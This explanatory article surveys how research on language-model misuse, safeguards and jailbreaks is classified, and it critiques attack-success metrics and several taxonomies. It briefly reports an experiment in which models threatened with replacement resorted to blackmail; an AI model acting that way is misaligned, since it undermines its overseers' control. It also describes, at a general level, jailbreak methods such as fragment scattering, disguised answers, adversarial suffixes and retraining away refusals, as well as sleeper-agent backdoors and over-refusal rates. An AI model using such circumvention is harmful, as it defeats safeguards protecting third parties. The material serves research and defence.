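# How research on language model misuse, safeguards and jailbreaks is classified

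## Language models, their safeguards and what a taxonomy does

Research on the misuse of large language models covers the harm people do with these systems, the safeguards developers build against it, and the ways people get around those safeguards. Many authors have tried to classify the thousands of papers on these subjects, but their schemes use different names and put the same work in different categories.

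A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or word fragment. Its predictions depend on billions of numbers, called parameters or weights, which the developer sets through training. During training, the program predicts the next word or fragment in an enormous body of text, and each wrong prediction changes the weights slightly. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini let users converse with such a model. The user enters a request, called a prompt, and the model generates an answer piece by piece. The choice of each piece usually involves some randomness, so the same prompt can produce different answers.

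A language model can help a criminal even if nobody trained it to. *Jailbreak Attacks and Defenses Against Large Language Models*, a survey by Yi, Liu and colleagues (2024), points out that harmful material inevitably gets into the training text. Removing that material would not eliminate the danger, much of which comes from ordinary skills. A model that can write a polite payment reminder from a bank can also write a fake one. *Use of LLMs for Illicit Purposes*, by Mozes, He and colleagues (2023), which divides the field into threats, prevention measures and vulnerabilities, traces the threats to this general ability to generate text.

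The first basic safeguard is refusal training. Before release, the developer trains the model further on examples and ratings that favour declining harmful requests, which changes the model's weights. This makes harmful answers unlikely but not impossible. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) put 50 harmful requests to Llama 2, an older Meta model, 100 times each, without any trick in the wording. For half of the requests, the model they used to grade the answers classified at least one of the 100 as harmful.

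The second is the content filter, a separate classifier that scores the request, the answer or both, and blocks whatever scores above a threshold. It leaves the main model's weights alone. Where to set the threshold is a matter of trade-offs: a low one catches more attacks but also produces more over-refusal, the blocking of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. A filter is one kind of guardrail, a name that Hong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, give to any policy, system message, filter or classifier that constrains a model while it is in use. (SoK stands for "systematization of knowledge", the usual label in computer security for a paper that organises and tests existing research.)

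### The basic terms

Misuse means a person using a model to cause harm or to help cause it. NIST, the US standards agency, uses the term more narrowly. Its taxonomy of attacks on AI lists misuse as one class of attack on generative systems, alongside evasion, poisoning and privacy attacks, so the model is the target. In the wider sense, the victim is usually someone else, and the model may be working as designed.

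Circumvention means getting a model to do what its safeguards exist to prevent. A jailbreak is circumvention by the model's user through what they enter. In prompt injection, instructions placed in the model's input override those of its developer or user. Jailbreaking and misuse can easily occur without each other. A fraudster who asks for a friendly business email may not trigger any safeguard, and so doesn't need a jailbreak. A researcher who jailbreaks a model to report the weakness harms nobody. The researcher is red teaming, which means testing a model by deliberately trying to make it misbehave.

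Attackers also differ in their access to the model. With black-box access, a person can only send inputs and read outputs, as any chatbot customer can. White-box access lets them read or change the model's internals. Anyone can have white-box access to an open-weight model, because its developer has published the parameters. Both safeguards are weaker on these models, since whoever runs one can leave out the filter and train away the refusals. In one experiment that Yi and colleagues review, a modest amount of further training brought two open-weight models' refusal rates on jailbreak prompts below 1%. IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, a sustainable-development institute's summary of the International AI Safety Report 2026, also notes that misuse of open-weight models is harder to prevent and trace.

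This kind of retraining is circumvention, but it is not a jailbreak under the definition above, because the attacker changes the model instead of giving it an input. Yi and colleagues still classify it as a jailbreak attack.

### Attack success rate and its judges

Most of the numbers in this literature are attack success rates, the share of harmful requests for which an attack gets an answer that a judge counts as harmful. If a researcher tries an attack on 50 requests and the judge counts 20 of the answers as harmful, the rate is 40%.

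An attack's success rate depends on the unit counted, which is easy to get wrong. Suppose a researcher tries each of 50 requests ten times, and 30 of the 500 answers are harmful, spread over 20 of the requests. The success rate is 6% if the researcher counts answers and 40% if they count requests. Papers differ in what they count. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026), an audit of jailbreak defences, divides jailbroken conversations by all conversations. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) observe that the published "attack success rate", despite its name, generally reflects goals met rather than attacks that worked.

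Extra tries therefore raise the success rate without any improvement in the attack. If each try succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in K tries is 1 − (1 − p)^K. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that with p at 1%, 90 tries give about a 60% chance of success. According to the International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025), sophisticated attackers got past safeguards around half the time when they had ten attempts. A success chance of under 7% per attempt would be enough to produce that rate if the attempts were independent, but a skilled attacker's are not, because the attacker learns from failure. Chouldechova and colleagues critique a published comparison in which a new method scored 89% and an older one 31%, but the new method had 392 answers per request to pick from and the older one had only one. A request with a 1% chance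 of success per answer would succeed 98% of the time over 392 answers, so the two scores are weak evidence of which method is better.

The judge is the person, classifier or model that decides whether an answer counts as harmful. People are slow and expensive, so most studies automate the job. The crudest method is keyword matching, which counts an answer as a success if it contains no stock refusal phrase. Other studies train a classifier or give a general language model a written rubric. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic's paper on an early version of its content filters, the rubric lists the topics a full answer would cover, and the judge checks whether enough of them appear. *Breaking the Assumptions* uses a classifier, and three people check a subset of its verdicts.

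The choice of scoring method can greatly change an attack's measured success rate. Nguyen and colleagues tested attacks that translate a request into a language with little training data. Across 150 combinations of request and model, the measured success rate was 96.0% with keyword matching, 62.7% with a trained classifier and 2.7% with a language model using a rubric. When the researchers read 50 final answers from one of the models, they found that 31 merely translated the request back into English, neither refusing it nor helping with it.

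The strictest judge is not necessarily the most accurate, and checking accuracy requires human labels. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six automated judges with such labels on two sets of answers. The best judge, which splits each harmful request into sub-questions and grades the answer on each, agreed with people on 92.3% of the first set and wrongly counted 5.8% of the failed jailbreaks as successes. On the second set, which leaves out plain refusals and so keeps the harder cases, human labellers rejected about a third of the successes reported by one widely used judge. Both sets are in English and fairly small, and each comes from a team that also designed one of the six judges, one of which was the best performer. The ranking is therefore less certain than the general finding that judges differ.

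Even two judges with the same overall accuracy can mislead in different directions. If the true success rate is α, a judge will on average report

(share of true successes it catches) × α + (share of failures it wrongly passes) × (1 − α).

A single judge can make one of two equally safe systems look safer than the other if it makes different errors on each. Chouldechova and colleagues show this with an example in which half of the jailbreak attempts on each system succeed. On one system, the judge catches 90% of successes and wrongly counts 30% of failures as successes, so it reports a success rate of 60%. On the other, it catches 76% of successes and wrongly counts 16% of failures as successes, so it reports 46%. The judge is right 80% of the time on both systems.

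### What a taxonomy sorts

A taxonomy is a set of named categories with rules for deciding what belongs in each. In this field, a taxonomy may sort harms (fraud, malware), techniques (rewording a request, retraining a model), safeguards (refusal training, filters) or whole papers. A scheme that sorts techniques neatly can work poorly for papers, because a single paper may describe two techniques, test them against four safeguards and mention a dozen harms.

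Schemes also differ in how many labels an item may have. Single labelling puts each item in one category and needs a rule for mixed cases, typically to classify them by their dominant feature. Multiple labelling gives an item every label that applies. Hong and colleagues, who reviewed 272 papers in a collection last updated in May 2026, use multiple labelling for techniques and safeguards, and contrast it with another recent review that classifies each method by its dominant mechanism. An attack that translates a request and also splits it into innocent-looking parts would get two of their labels. It would get only one if classified by its dominant mechanism, and a reader searching under the other label would miss it.

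The usual tests of a taxonomy are that its categories do not overlap and that they leave nothing out. Nickerson, Varshney and Muntermann (2013), in *A method for taxonomy development and its application in information systems*, include both in their definition of a taxonomy as a set of dimensions, each with at least two possible values, where every object has exactly one value on every dimension. In computer security, Howard and Longstaff (1998), in *A Common Language for Computer Security Incidents*, had already listed the tests first among six characteristics of a satisfactory taxonomy. They showed how plain lists of attack types fail, since such lists had separate entries for "virus" and "logic bomb" (code that does its damage when some condition is met), although a virus may contain a logic bomb. Authors still cite the tests, as in *A Technical Taxonomy of LLM Agent Communication Protocols*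 (2026), but often do not report whether their own categories pass. Kundisch, Muntermann and colleagues (2022), in *An update for taxonomy designers*, found that of 160 papers that built taxonomies, 48% made clear whether the categories excluded one another and 37% whether they covered everything.

Dividing attacks into black-box and white-box by access to the model leaves some cases unclear. Some attackers can see the probabilities behind each word, or control how the model picks among them, without touching the weights. Yi and colleagues class attacks on that picking process as white-box. Hong and colleagues put them under black-box in a tree of techniques with only those two main branches, although they recognise a "gray-box" level in between. A taxonomy can also fail to cover some papers. Hong and colleagues began by grouping papers as attack, defence, benchmark or dataset, and a critique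 of measurement like that of Chouldechova and colleagues does not clearly fit any of the four.

A classification that gives papers several labels can still pass the first test if each label becomes a separate yes-or-no question. "Attack, defence or evaluation?" has no single answer for a paper that presents all three. "Does it present an attack?", "Does it present a defence?" and "Does it present an evaluation?" each have exactly one answer for every paper, provided the terms are clear, and together they form a taxonomy in Nickerson's strict sense. However, turning every category into its own dimension makes the taxonomy longer, and Nickerson and colleagues also want a useful taxonomy to be concise.

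### One paper, three possible labels

In the Anthropic paper *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) first attack the company's earlier safeguard, which used one filter to check requests and another to check answers. They report that two classes of attack got through. In the first, the attacker scatters fragments of a harmful request through harmless text. In the second, the attacker gets the model to disguise its answer so that a filter checking only the answer detects nothing wrong.

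A replacement system reads each answer together with the request that led to it. Red teamers tested both systems and found 13 serious weaknesses in the old one over 695,000 queries and 2 in the new one over 226,000, or roughly 1.9 and 0.9 per 100,000. The comparison is imprecise because they found only two weaknesses in the new system. Further changes reduced the computation required, and the final version flagged 0.05% of real traffic, while the original filters had refused 0.38%.

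One paper could be classified as an attack, a defence or an evaluation, because it opens with new attacks, ends with a better filter, and describes more than 1,700 hours of red teaming on the final version. Most readers would probably call it a defence paper, since its main aim is to offer the filter, but someone collecting known weaknesses of filters would want it listed under attacks.

Now imagine a field of 100 papers, of which 45 only attack, 35 only defend and 20 resemble Anthropic's.

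| Filing rule for the 20 mixed papers | Attack | Defence | Evaluation | Total labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By what comes first | 65 | 35 | 0 | 100 |
| By what the authors finally propose | 45 | 55 | 0 | 100 |
| By the testing | 45 | 35 | 20 | 100 |
| Every label that applies | 65 | 55 | 20 | 140 |

Attack research leads defence research by 30 papers under the first rule and trails it by 10 under the second, although the papers are the same. The choice of rule also affects trends. If the only new papers the following year are 20 mixed ones, attack research surges under the first rule while defence research doesn't grow, and the reverse happens under the second. Under multiple labelling, all three categories grow, but there are more labels than papers, so 65 attack labels cover 65% of the papers but make up only 46% of the labels.

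## Threats, prevention measures and vulnerabilities: a scheme from 2023

The taxonomy that Mozes and colleagues published in August 2023 has only three main categories, connected by a causal argument. Language models' ability to generate text creates threats, and developers respond with prevention measures. These measures are imperfect and leave vulnerabilities, and attackers who exploit these bring back the original threats.

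Phishing shows how threats, prevention measures and vulnerabilities connect. A phishing email poses as a message from someone the victim trusts, to get them to open an attachment or give away a password. In a 2023 paper that Mozes and colleagues review, Hazell had OpenAI's models write personalised phishing emails to 600 British members of Parliament, using their Wikipedia articles. Hazell estimated that 1,000 such emails would cost about $10, though the paper doesn't measure whether they would fool anyone. A developer can respond to this threat by training the model to refuse or by adding a filter, but attackers can bypass these safeguards and restore the threat. Kang and colleagues got past the filters on OpenAI's models with most of the attacks they tried, on requests that included phishing. They also had the models write scam emails, and ChatGPT's scored highly for being convincing.

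| Category | What the scheme puts in it |
|---|---|
| Threats (6) | Fraud, impersonation and social engineering; malware; scientific misconduct; misinformation; data memorisation; data poisoning |
| Prevention measures (7) | Detecting AI-written text; red teaming; content filtering; reinforcement learning from human feedback; safety instructions; methods against memorisation; methods against poisoning |
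| Vulnerabilities (2) | Prompt injection; jailbreaking |

Social engineering means manipulating people into giving up information or access. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common form of refusal training, people compare a model's answers and the developer trains the model to give the kind they prefer.

Mozes and colleagues use the word "vulnerability" loosely. They take the definition from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, a weakness that an attacker can exploit, and narrow it to flaws that result from imperfect prevention, but both entries in the category are attacks. The weaknesses behind them appear later, in a study by Wei and colleagues that traces jailbreaks to two causes. One is a conflict between a model's training to follow instructions and its training to be safe. The other is that safety training covers fewer kinds of input than general training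 does, so a model may be able to interpret a request in an unusual encoding but fail to refuse it. Listing weaknesses and attacks separately would be easy and would help developers, since many attacks may exploit the same weakness.

The list of vulnerabilities is also shorter than the argument implies, since each imperfect prevention measure should leave a weakness of its own. Mozes and colleagues report that paraphrasing a text can defeat a watermark, a statistical pattern in a model's word choices that lets software recognise its output. Someone who does this to spread misinformation has bypassed a prevention measure and made a threat possible again, as the argument predicts. But the scheme lists only prompt injection and jailbreaking as vulnerabilities. Paraphrasing fits neither category, and the paper discusses it as a limitation of detectors.

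### Earlier schemes

Earlier authors had sorted the dangers of language models in other ways, and Mozes and colleagues compare their own scheme with several of these. In 2022, Weidinger and colleagues listed 21 risks in six areas:

- discrimination, hate speech and exclusion
- information hazards
- misinformation harms
- malicious uses
- harms from human-computer interaction
- environmental and socioeconomic harms

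They also distinguished risks that had already been observed from those that were only anticipated. Their scheme sorts risks by harm, and none of its six areas covers ways to get around safeguards. Mozes and colleagues point out that some of these techniques, such as prompt injection, emerged after the scheme was published.

The other three schemes date from 2023. Huang and colleagues sort problems by origin into inherent issues (such as factual errors), intended attacks, and unintended bugs that developers introduce. Gupta and colleagues, who rely mainly on news articles and blog posts, cover only ChatGPT and sort mostly by its role as a target of attacks, a tool for attacking others or a tool for defending against attacks. A further category covers social, legal and ethical problems. Greshake and colleagues cover only prompt injection, which they sort by how the instructions reach the model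 and by the resulting harm.

A fraudster who jailbreaks ChatGPT to write phishing emails would fall under malicious uses in Weidinger and colleagues' scheme and under intended attacks in Huang and colleagues'. Gupta and colleagues' scheme would need two labels, since the fraudster attacks ChatGPT and also uses it to attack other people. None of these labels shows that the fraudster needed the jailbreak to get the emails. The main advantage of the 2023 scheme is that it records this connection. However, it has little room for harms that don't follow the same pattern. It leaves out discrimination and environmental damage, as well as the defensive use of ChatGPT.

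### Which papers the scheme rests on

Mozes and colleagues gathered the literature from their own expertise, without a systematic search, and say they cannot guarantee completeness. The collection includes news articles and preprints, which are papers that authors post before a journal or conference has accepted them. They counted how many of the scientific papers they considered relevant had passed peer review.

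| Section | Papers | Peer-reviewed | Share | Publication dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threats | 36 | 27 | 75% | 2004–2023 |
| Prevention measures | 42 | 20 | 48% | 2011–2023 |
| Vulnerabilities | 15 | 3 | 20% | 2019–2023 |
| All | 93 | 50 | 54% | 2004–2023 |

The table shows that most of the work this survey covered on jailbreaking and prompt injection had not passed peer review by August 2023. That doesn't mean the work was worse, since peer review takes months and interest in these attacks was new. Greshake and colleagues' paper, for example, came out later that year in the proceedings of an ACM workshop, and Li and Fung cite that version in *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025). The numbers are also small, so three more acceptances would have doubled the share for vulnerabilities to 40%.

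The table also cannot show how much research there was on each subject. The survey includes almost three times as many papers on prevention as on vulnerabilities, but that may only reflect which papers its four authors knew.

The differences in peer review between the categories depend partly on how papers are classified. Research on data poisoning is much older than large language models, and the 2004 paper in the threats section is about poisoning. Suppose ten of the 27 peer-reviewed threat papers are also about poisoning. Moving those ten to vulnerabilities, on the ground that poisoning is an attack, would lower the peer-reviewed share of threat papers from 75% to 65% and raise that of vulnerability papers from 20% to 52%.

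Later surveys have been more systematic. For their survey *AI Safety Landscape for Large Language Models* (2024, revised 2026), Chen, Gong and colleagues searched scholarly databases with fixed keyword combinations, then followed the references and citations of key papers. Two authors independently screened titles and abstracts against stated criteria. This makes the selection easier to check, but a keyword search can still miss papers that use other names for the same thing, a real risk in this field.

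### Hard cases

Language models can memorise and reproduce passages from their training text, including people's names, phone numbers and addresses. In experiments by Carlini and colleagues, the open model GPT-Neo 6B correctly completed almost 60% of the sequences they took from its training data. Mozes and colleagues list memorisation as a threat, although it is a property of the model rather than a use of it, and personal data can leak to someone who wasn't looking for it.

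One fix is to name the threat after what a person does, extracting personal data, and to treat memorisation as the weakness that makes it possible. The four-step argument then works well. Haoran Li and colleagues found that ChatGPT refused direct requests for private information but gave out email addresses and phone numbers after a jailbreak. Bing Chat gave them out without one, probably because it could search the web. Accidental leaks would remain outside the scheme, which seems right for a taxonomy of illicit use.

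Data poisoning is harder to fit into the scheme. An attacker adds examples to the training data so that the model learns behavior the attacker wants. A model that classifies texts as positive or negative might learn to label any text that mentions James Bond as negative, but otherwise behave normally. The attacker may never use the finished model, and the victims may be its ordinary users. Poisoning also works on systems that only classify text, so the danger doesn't come from the ability to generate it.

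Mozes and colleagues also apply the poisoning category inconsistently. They define poisoning as deliberate and say they cover only intended attacks, but they describe the bias that models pick up from web text as "unintended data poisoning". They also put one poisoning study, about planting examples in very large web datasets, under indirect prompt injection. These entries would be easy to fix. Poisoning itself needs a new category for attacks on the model. Adding one weakens the argument, because someone can poison a model without getting round any safeguard, so the scheme would no longer be a single chain of cause and effect.

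Mozes and colleagues count red teaming as prevention, although they describe it as a tool for identifying and measuring harmful output. In one of their examples, Ganguli and colleagues collected 38,961 attacks by 324 crowdworkers on models of three sizes and four types. The results showed which models were harder to attack successfully but did not in themselves make any model safer.

There is still some justification for labelling red teaming as prevention. Bai and colleagues used crowdworkers' red-teaming conversations to train a less harmful model, so in that case red teaming did contribute to prevention. A fourth main category for evaluation would solve the problem, as long as a paper can be filed under both evaluation and prevention.

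WormGPT is a tool for criminals that can generate malware. Its makers built it on GPT-J, an open-weight model with no refusal training, so its users have no safeguards to circumvent. Mozes and colleagues mention it under malware, which is reasonable because a threat can exist without any prevention measure.

The scheme lists only prompt injection and jailbreaking as vulnerabilities, leaving out two other ways people get harmful output from models. One is to train the refusals out of an open-weight model. This defeats a safeguard, so it could be added to the list. The other is to use a model that never had safeguards. This isn't a vulnerability in the scheme's sense, because no prevention measure has failed. To cover it, the scheme would need a yes-or-no field for whether a model had any safeguards in the first place, which would be easy to add.

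The scheme has no category for over-refusal, in which a model turns down harmless requests, but the behaviour appears under both prevention measures and threats. Mozes and colleagues report it as a side effect of prevention, under the limitations of RLHF. They cite Röttger and colleagues, who wrote 200 harmless prompts that look dangerous, such as a question about building a weapon in the video game Minecraft. Llama 2 fully refused almost 40% of them and GPT-4 refused 6%. Among the threats, over-refusal is the aim of an attack described by Shu and colleagues, who showed that poisoning a model's training data can make it refuse ordinary requests with plausible excuses.

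The scheme omits over-refusal because it covers only the failures that let an attacker in. By that standard, a model that refused everything would be perfectly safe. Listing over-refusal as a drawback of prevention would fix this. Li and Fung describe a filter that stopped nearly all the machine-generated attack prompts in one study but also flagged about one in ten harmless prompts. The new entry would still fall outside the cycle, because over-refusal harms legitimate users and normally doesn't lead back to a threat.

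### What later surveys kept and changed

Li and Fung posted five versions of their survey between 24 May and 24 August 2025, and its main categories changed between versions. They don't cite the 2023 scheme, so the similarities probably don't come directly from it.

| Item | Mozes and colleagues, 2023 | Li and Fung, May 2025 | Li and Fung, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing emails written with a model | Threats | Misuse | Misuse |
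| Poisoned training data | Threats | Adversarial attacks | Training-time attacks |
| Jailbreak text found by automated search | Vulnerabilities | Prompt injection and jailbreaking; also adversarial attacks | Inference-time attacks |
| Memorised training data | Threats | No category of its own | No category of its own |
| An agent that deceives its operator | No category | Risks in autonomous agents | Risks in autonomous agents |

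In the May version, Li and Fung had one category for prompt injection and jailbreaking and another for adversarial attacks, which covered both poisoned training data and small changes to a model's input. Some techniques belonged in both. Zou and colleagues developed a method that automatically searches for a string of seemingly meaningless text that makes a model comply with a harmful request when added to it. Li and Fung discussed this method once as a jailbreak and again as a change to the input, and they acknowledged that such strings make the two hard to distinguish.

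By August they had divided attacks by timing into training-time attacks, which corrupt the model before release, and inference-time attacks, which manipulate the input of a finished model. Zou and colleagues' method now fits only one category, and poisoning no longer shares a category with changes to a model's input. The new division is cleaner but not perfect, because some poisoned models misbehave only when a particular phrase appears in the input, so the attack begins in training and takes effect in use.

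In the revised text, Li and Fung also criticise other surveys for listing prompt injection and jailbreaking as two kinds of attack. In their view, prompt injection is a technique and jailbreaking is one of the goals it can serve, so listing them together is like listing "lock-picking" next to "burglary". The objection applies to Mozes and colleagues, whose category of vulnerabilities contains only these two. It also applies in part to Li and Fung's own May version, where they put both in a single category but described jailbreaking as another, often overlapping, form of manipulation.

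Li and Fung's revision links circumvention to misuse more explicitly. In May, they described misuse only as people exploiting what models can do. They later added that attackers can use prompt injection or poisoned training to remove a model's constraints and then misuse it, which is close to the last step of the 2023 argument. But they also report evidence that attackers often don't need to remove the constraints first. Roy and colleagues got several commercial models to produce working phishing emails and copies of well-known brands' websites, often without a complex jailbreak. The 2023 cycle therefore describes one route to misuse, and probably not the usual one for requests that look innocent.

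Several cases remain hard to classify. Li and Fung list red teaming as a way of detecting attacks, which describes it more accurately, but they still put it in a table of defences. Over-refusal still has no category of its own, although they list it in the same table among the threats that one training method targets. Some work has changed category without becoming easier to place. PoisonGPT, for example, is a copy of GPT-J that two researchers altered to state falsehoods and then uploaded under a misleading name. Mozes and colleagues file it under data poisoning, while Li and Fung file it under misuse.

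The largest addition is the category for autonomous agents, models that can plan and use tools. Li and Fung describe an experiment in which Lynch and colleagues put 16 models in charge of email at fictional companies. When the researchers threatened two of the models with replacement, each resorted to blackmail in 96% of runs. Nobody was misusing the models or circumventing a safeguard, so the 2023 argument does not cover this case. The new category also overlaps with training-time attacks. Researchers have built "sleeper agents", models trained to behave well until a trigger appears, and Li and Fung discuss them both as a training-time attack and as a risk in agents.

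Other surveys classify these topics differently. *Large Language Model Safety* (2024) has four areas: value misalignment, robustness to attack, misuse and autonomous AI risks. Like Li and Fung's survey, it separates attacks on a model from the use of a model against other people, but it puts privacy under value misalignment, next to social bias and toxicity. Chen and colleagues use three layers. Security belongs to "Trustworthy AI", privacy to "Responsible AI" and misuse to "Ecosystemic Safe AI", so the threats that Mozes and colleagues put in one list are spread over all three. This may suit an organisation that has a separate team for each layer. But when a fraudster jailbreaks a chatbot to write phishing emails, the jailbreak falls under security and the emails under misuse, and the layers alone don't show that one led to the other.

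## Misuse: sorting by harm, tactic and intent

One of the six threats in the 2023 scheme, "fraud, impersonation and social engineering", combines a harm with two techniques for causing it. But people also impersonate others for reasons other than fraud, such as discrediting a politician. Misuse can be sorted separately by harm, by technique and by the actor behind it.

A recent influence campaign in Latin America would be classified differently by harm, by tactic and by intent. OpenAI banned the ChatGPT accounts behind it in October 2026 and named it "Dark Clark" in *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that the operators appeared to be in Russia and mainly wanted to damage Ukraine's reputation. They used ChatGPT to create fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings.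 They also controlled a supposed research centre through an invented person, Mia Clark. Johnson (2026) describes a fake recording of Ukraine's consul in Ecuador insulting Ecuadorians in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks*. In another fake recording, a water company employee claimed that Bolivia's government was about to cut off the supply to La Paz. The government denied the claim.

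| Sorted by | Usual categories | Where this campaign belongs |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | Fraud; cyberattack; weapons; influence operations; abuse imagery | Influence operations |
| Tactic | Impersonating a real person; inventing a persona; faking evidence; producing content in bulk | The first three |
| Actor | State body; criminal group; company; political activist; private individual | Uncertain |

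This case is easy to classify by harm but harder to classify by tactic. According to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), the operators mostly used ChatGPT to write reports on their work for unnamed superiors. Sorting by tactic takes three labels and still misses these reports, which help the campaign run but don't deceive anyone outside it.

The actor behind a campaign is the hardest to establish. OpenAI found signs that the campaign was connected to Politology, which journalists have described as a successor to the influence operations of the late Yevgeny Prigozhin, head of the Wagner mercenary group. It did not attribute the campaign to any government agency. On the same day, it disclosed an Iranian campaign that used seven invented journalists to place almost 100 articles and appeared to be the work of a firm for hire. The two campaigns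 fall into the same category when sorted by harm, but perhaps not when sorted by actor.

The best way to classify misuse depends on what the classification is for. A government deciding which dangers to spend money on needs misuse sorted by harm, while prosecutors need it sorted by actor. Sorting by tactic is more useful to someone designing a filter, because the text of a request is available to the filter but the purpose behind it usually isn't. Sorting by actor is becoming less reliable. Investigators used to take a sophisticated cyberattack as a sign of a well-resourced group. In Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), the company's investigators say they can no longer do so, because a politically motivated hacker with stolen access keys, several unconnected criminals and a state spy had each sustained attacks on many victims with AI's help.

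### Categories built from reported cases

*Generative AI Misuse* (Marchal, Xu and colleagues, 2024) presents what appears to be the first large scheme based on observed cases. The researchers, from Google DeepMind and two other parts of Google, collected media reports published between January 2023 and March 2024, using a tool that monitors social media, blogs and news sites, as well as a manual keyword search. After removing duplicates and irrelevant cases, they had 191. Two researchers independently read each report and noted the tactics involved, starting with categories from earlier literature and revising them as they went. They settled disagreements by discussion and do not report how often they had initially agreed. When a report included enough detail, they also recorded the actor, the target and one main goal.

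The scheme first separates tactics that exploit what an AI system can do from tactics that attack the system itself. It then divides fakes of people by whether the person is real, whether the fake acts in real time and how it is used. Robocalls in President Biden's voice, apparently meant to keep New Hampshire voters at home, count as "impersonation". An altered photograph that showed detained Indian wrestlers smiling is "appropriated likeness", because the picture is static. Invented social media users who defended the United Arab Emirates' presidency of a climate summit count as "sockpuppeting".

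| Tactic | Times recorded | Links to text |
|---|---|---|
| Impersonation | 55 | 3 |
| Scaling and amplification (bulk content) | 34 | 24 |
| Sockpuppeting | 31 | 18 |
| Falsification (fake evidence) | 29 | 12 |
| Non-consensual intimate imagery | 22 | 1 |
| Appropriated likeness | 20 | 4 |
| Four other ways of exploiting AI | 28 | 16 |
| Attacks on AI systems | 30 | Not given |
| Total | 249 | 78 |

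The middle column gives totals from the paper's table of tactics and goals. The last column shows how often the researchers linked a tactic with text, as opposed to images, audio or video. Impersonation is the most common tactic overall, but it is mostly a misuse of voice and video generators and hardly ever involved text. Citations of this paper for the claim that impersonation is the main misuse of AI need that qualification. For language models, the most common tactic was producing content in bulk, followed by sockpuppeting.

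Marchal and colleagues also report that 27% of cases aimed to influence public opinion, 21% to make money and 18% to commit fraud. These are shares of the 249 tactics rather than of cases, since the 27% is 66 of 249, so a case with three tactics counts three times as much as a case with one. If influence campaigns like Dark Clark tend to combine more tactics than simple scams do, they make up less than 27% of cases.

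The categories are mostly clear, with one deliberate exception. Sexual images of adults without their consent and sexual images of children each have their own category, although making them may involve any of the three tactics for faking people. Marchal and colleagues separate them because such images do exceptional damage and because companies generally prohibit creating them, regardless of how they are used. That is sensible for a company's safety team, but it puts two harms in a list of tactics.

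Of the 30 recorded attacks on AI systems, 28 came from researchers testing or demonstrating weaknesses, including all four instances of jailbreaking. The other two were a tool that lets artists poison image models trained on their work without permission, and a chatbot offered without restrictions. This weakly supports the earlier evidence that much misuse does not require getting around safeguards. The support is weak because people who jailbreak chatbots to commit fraud have no reason to tell journalists, and Marchal and colleagues acknowledge that the true number may be higher.

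The same problem affects other covert uses. News outlets favour sensational stories, and companies may keep attacks on themselves private. The dataset has only three tactics with cyberattack as the goal. Surveillance and market manipulation are listed as possible goals but don't appear in the table of counts.

### What the 2026 reports add

The International AI Safety Report 2026 sorts misuse by harm. In IISD's summary, malicious use is one of three broad risk groups and covers criminal activity, influence and manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons. Criminal activity includes fraud and abuse imagery. Anthropic's September 2026 threat report uses seven areas: cyber operations, influence operations, surveillance, scams and fraud, biological misuse, conventional weapons, and distillation (training one model on another's outputs).

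Distillation differs from other misuse because the victim is the developer whose model someone copies. Marchal and colleagues would probably have classed it with attacks on AI systems, where they recorded only one case of model extraction, by academics. Such copying has since become a common commercial problem. In February, Google (2026) reported frequent extraction attempts by private companies around the world, but it had not seen advanced persistent threats (hacking groups, many of them state-backed) attack leading models directly.

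AI developers publish several figures on misuse, but each counts something different. OpenAI has exposed 30 covert influence operations in two and a half years, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). Anthropic analysed 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. About 560 of them (67.3%) had used AI for offensive tooling such as malware, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026). Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) describes a shift towards "industrial-scale" use by attackers. Google's findings that month included the first attacker it had identified with a zero-day exploit (one for a flaw unknown to the software's makers) that it believes AI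 helped to develop.

These figures don't show that cyberattacks are more common than influence operations. One operation may involve dozens of accounts, and the 67.3% is a share of accounts that Anthropic had already banned for cyber activity. Anthropic also warns that the cases in its September report are the most notable ones, not typical misuse. A developer also mostly sees what happens on its own service. OpenAI notes in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) that attackers may use different models at different stages, and some of those may be open-weight models that no company monitors.

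Press reports and developers' reports therefore have nearly opposite gaps. Journalists see the fake recording but seldom the request that produced it, while developers see the request but often have to guess what came of it. OpenAI warned that the Dark Clark operators took credit for events they had nothing to do with.

### Observed, tested and anticipated misuse

Weidinger and colleagues separated observed from anticipated risks in 2022. Laboratory demonstrations that a misuse is possible are a third kind of evidence, between the two. The mix of these three kinds of evidence varies greatly from one harm to another.

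| Harm | In real use | In tests | What dominates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | Scammers who faked several colleagues on a video call got $25 million from one employee | Models wrote personalised phishing emails to 600 members of Parliament | Observed |
| Abuse imagery | Teenagers shared AI-made nudes of other pupils | Little testing needed | Observed |
| Cyberattack | Agents did nearly all the work in one large theft of login tokens | An agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software in a competition | Observed, by late 2026 |
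| Influence operations | OpenAI exposed 30 covert operations | AI-written text changed people's beliefs as well as human-written text did | Observed for use, tested for persuasion |
| Biological and chemical weapons | Anthropic disrupted activity that it classed as biological misuse | Developers could not rule out meaningful help to novices | Tested and anticipated |

The evidence on cyberattacks has changed the fastest. In February 2026, the International AI Safety Report found that AI systems "cannot reliably execute long, multi-stage attack sequences" without people, as quoted in TechInformed's *AI still can't run reliable end-to-end cyberattacks without humans, report finds*. By September, AI carried out or coordinated the attack in most of the operations that Anthropic described. One Russian espionage group used agents to check whether security products detected its malware and to rebuild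 it if they did. People still chose the targets and reviewed what the agents stole, so the two findings conflict less than they seem. But the February finding is now an outdated guide to what attackers do.

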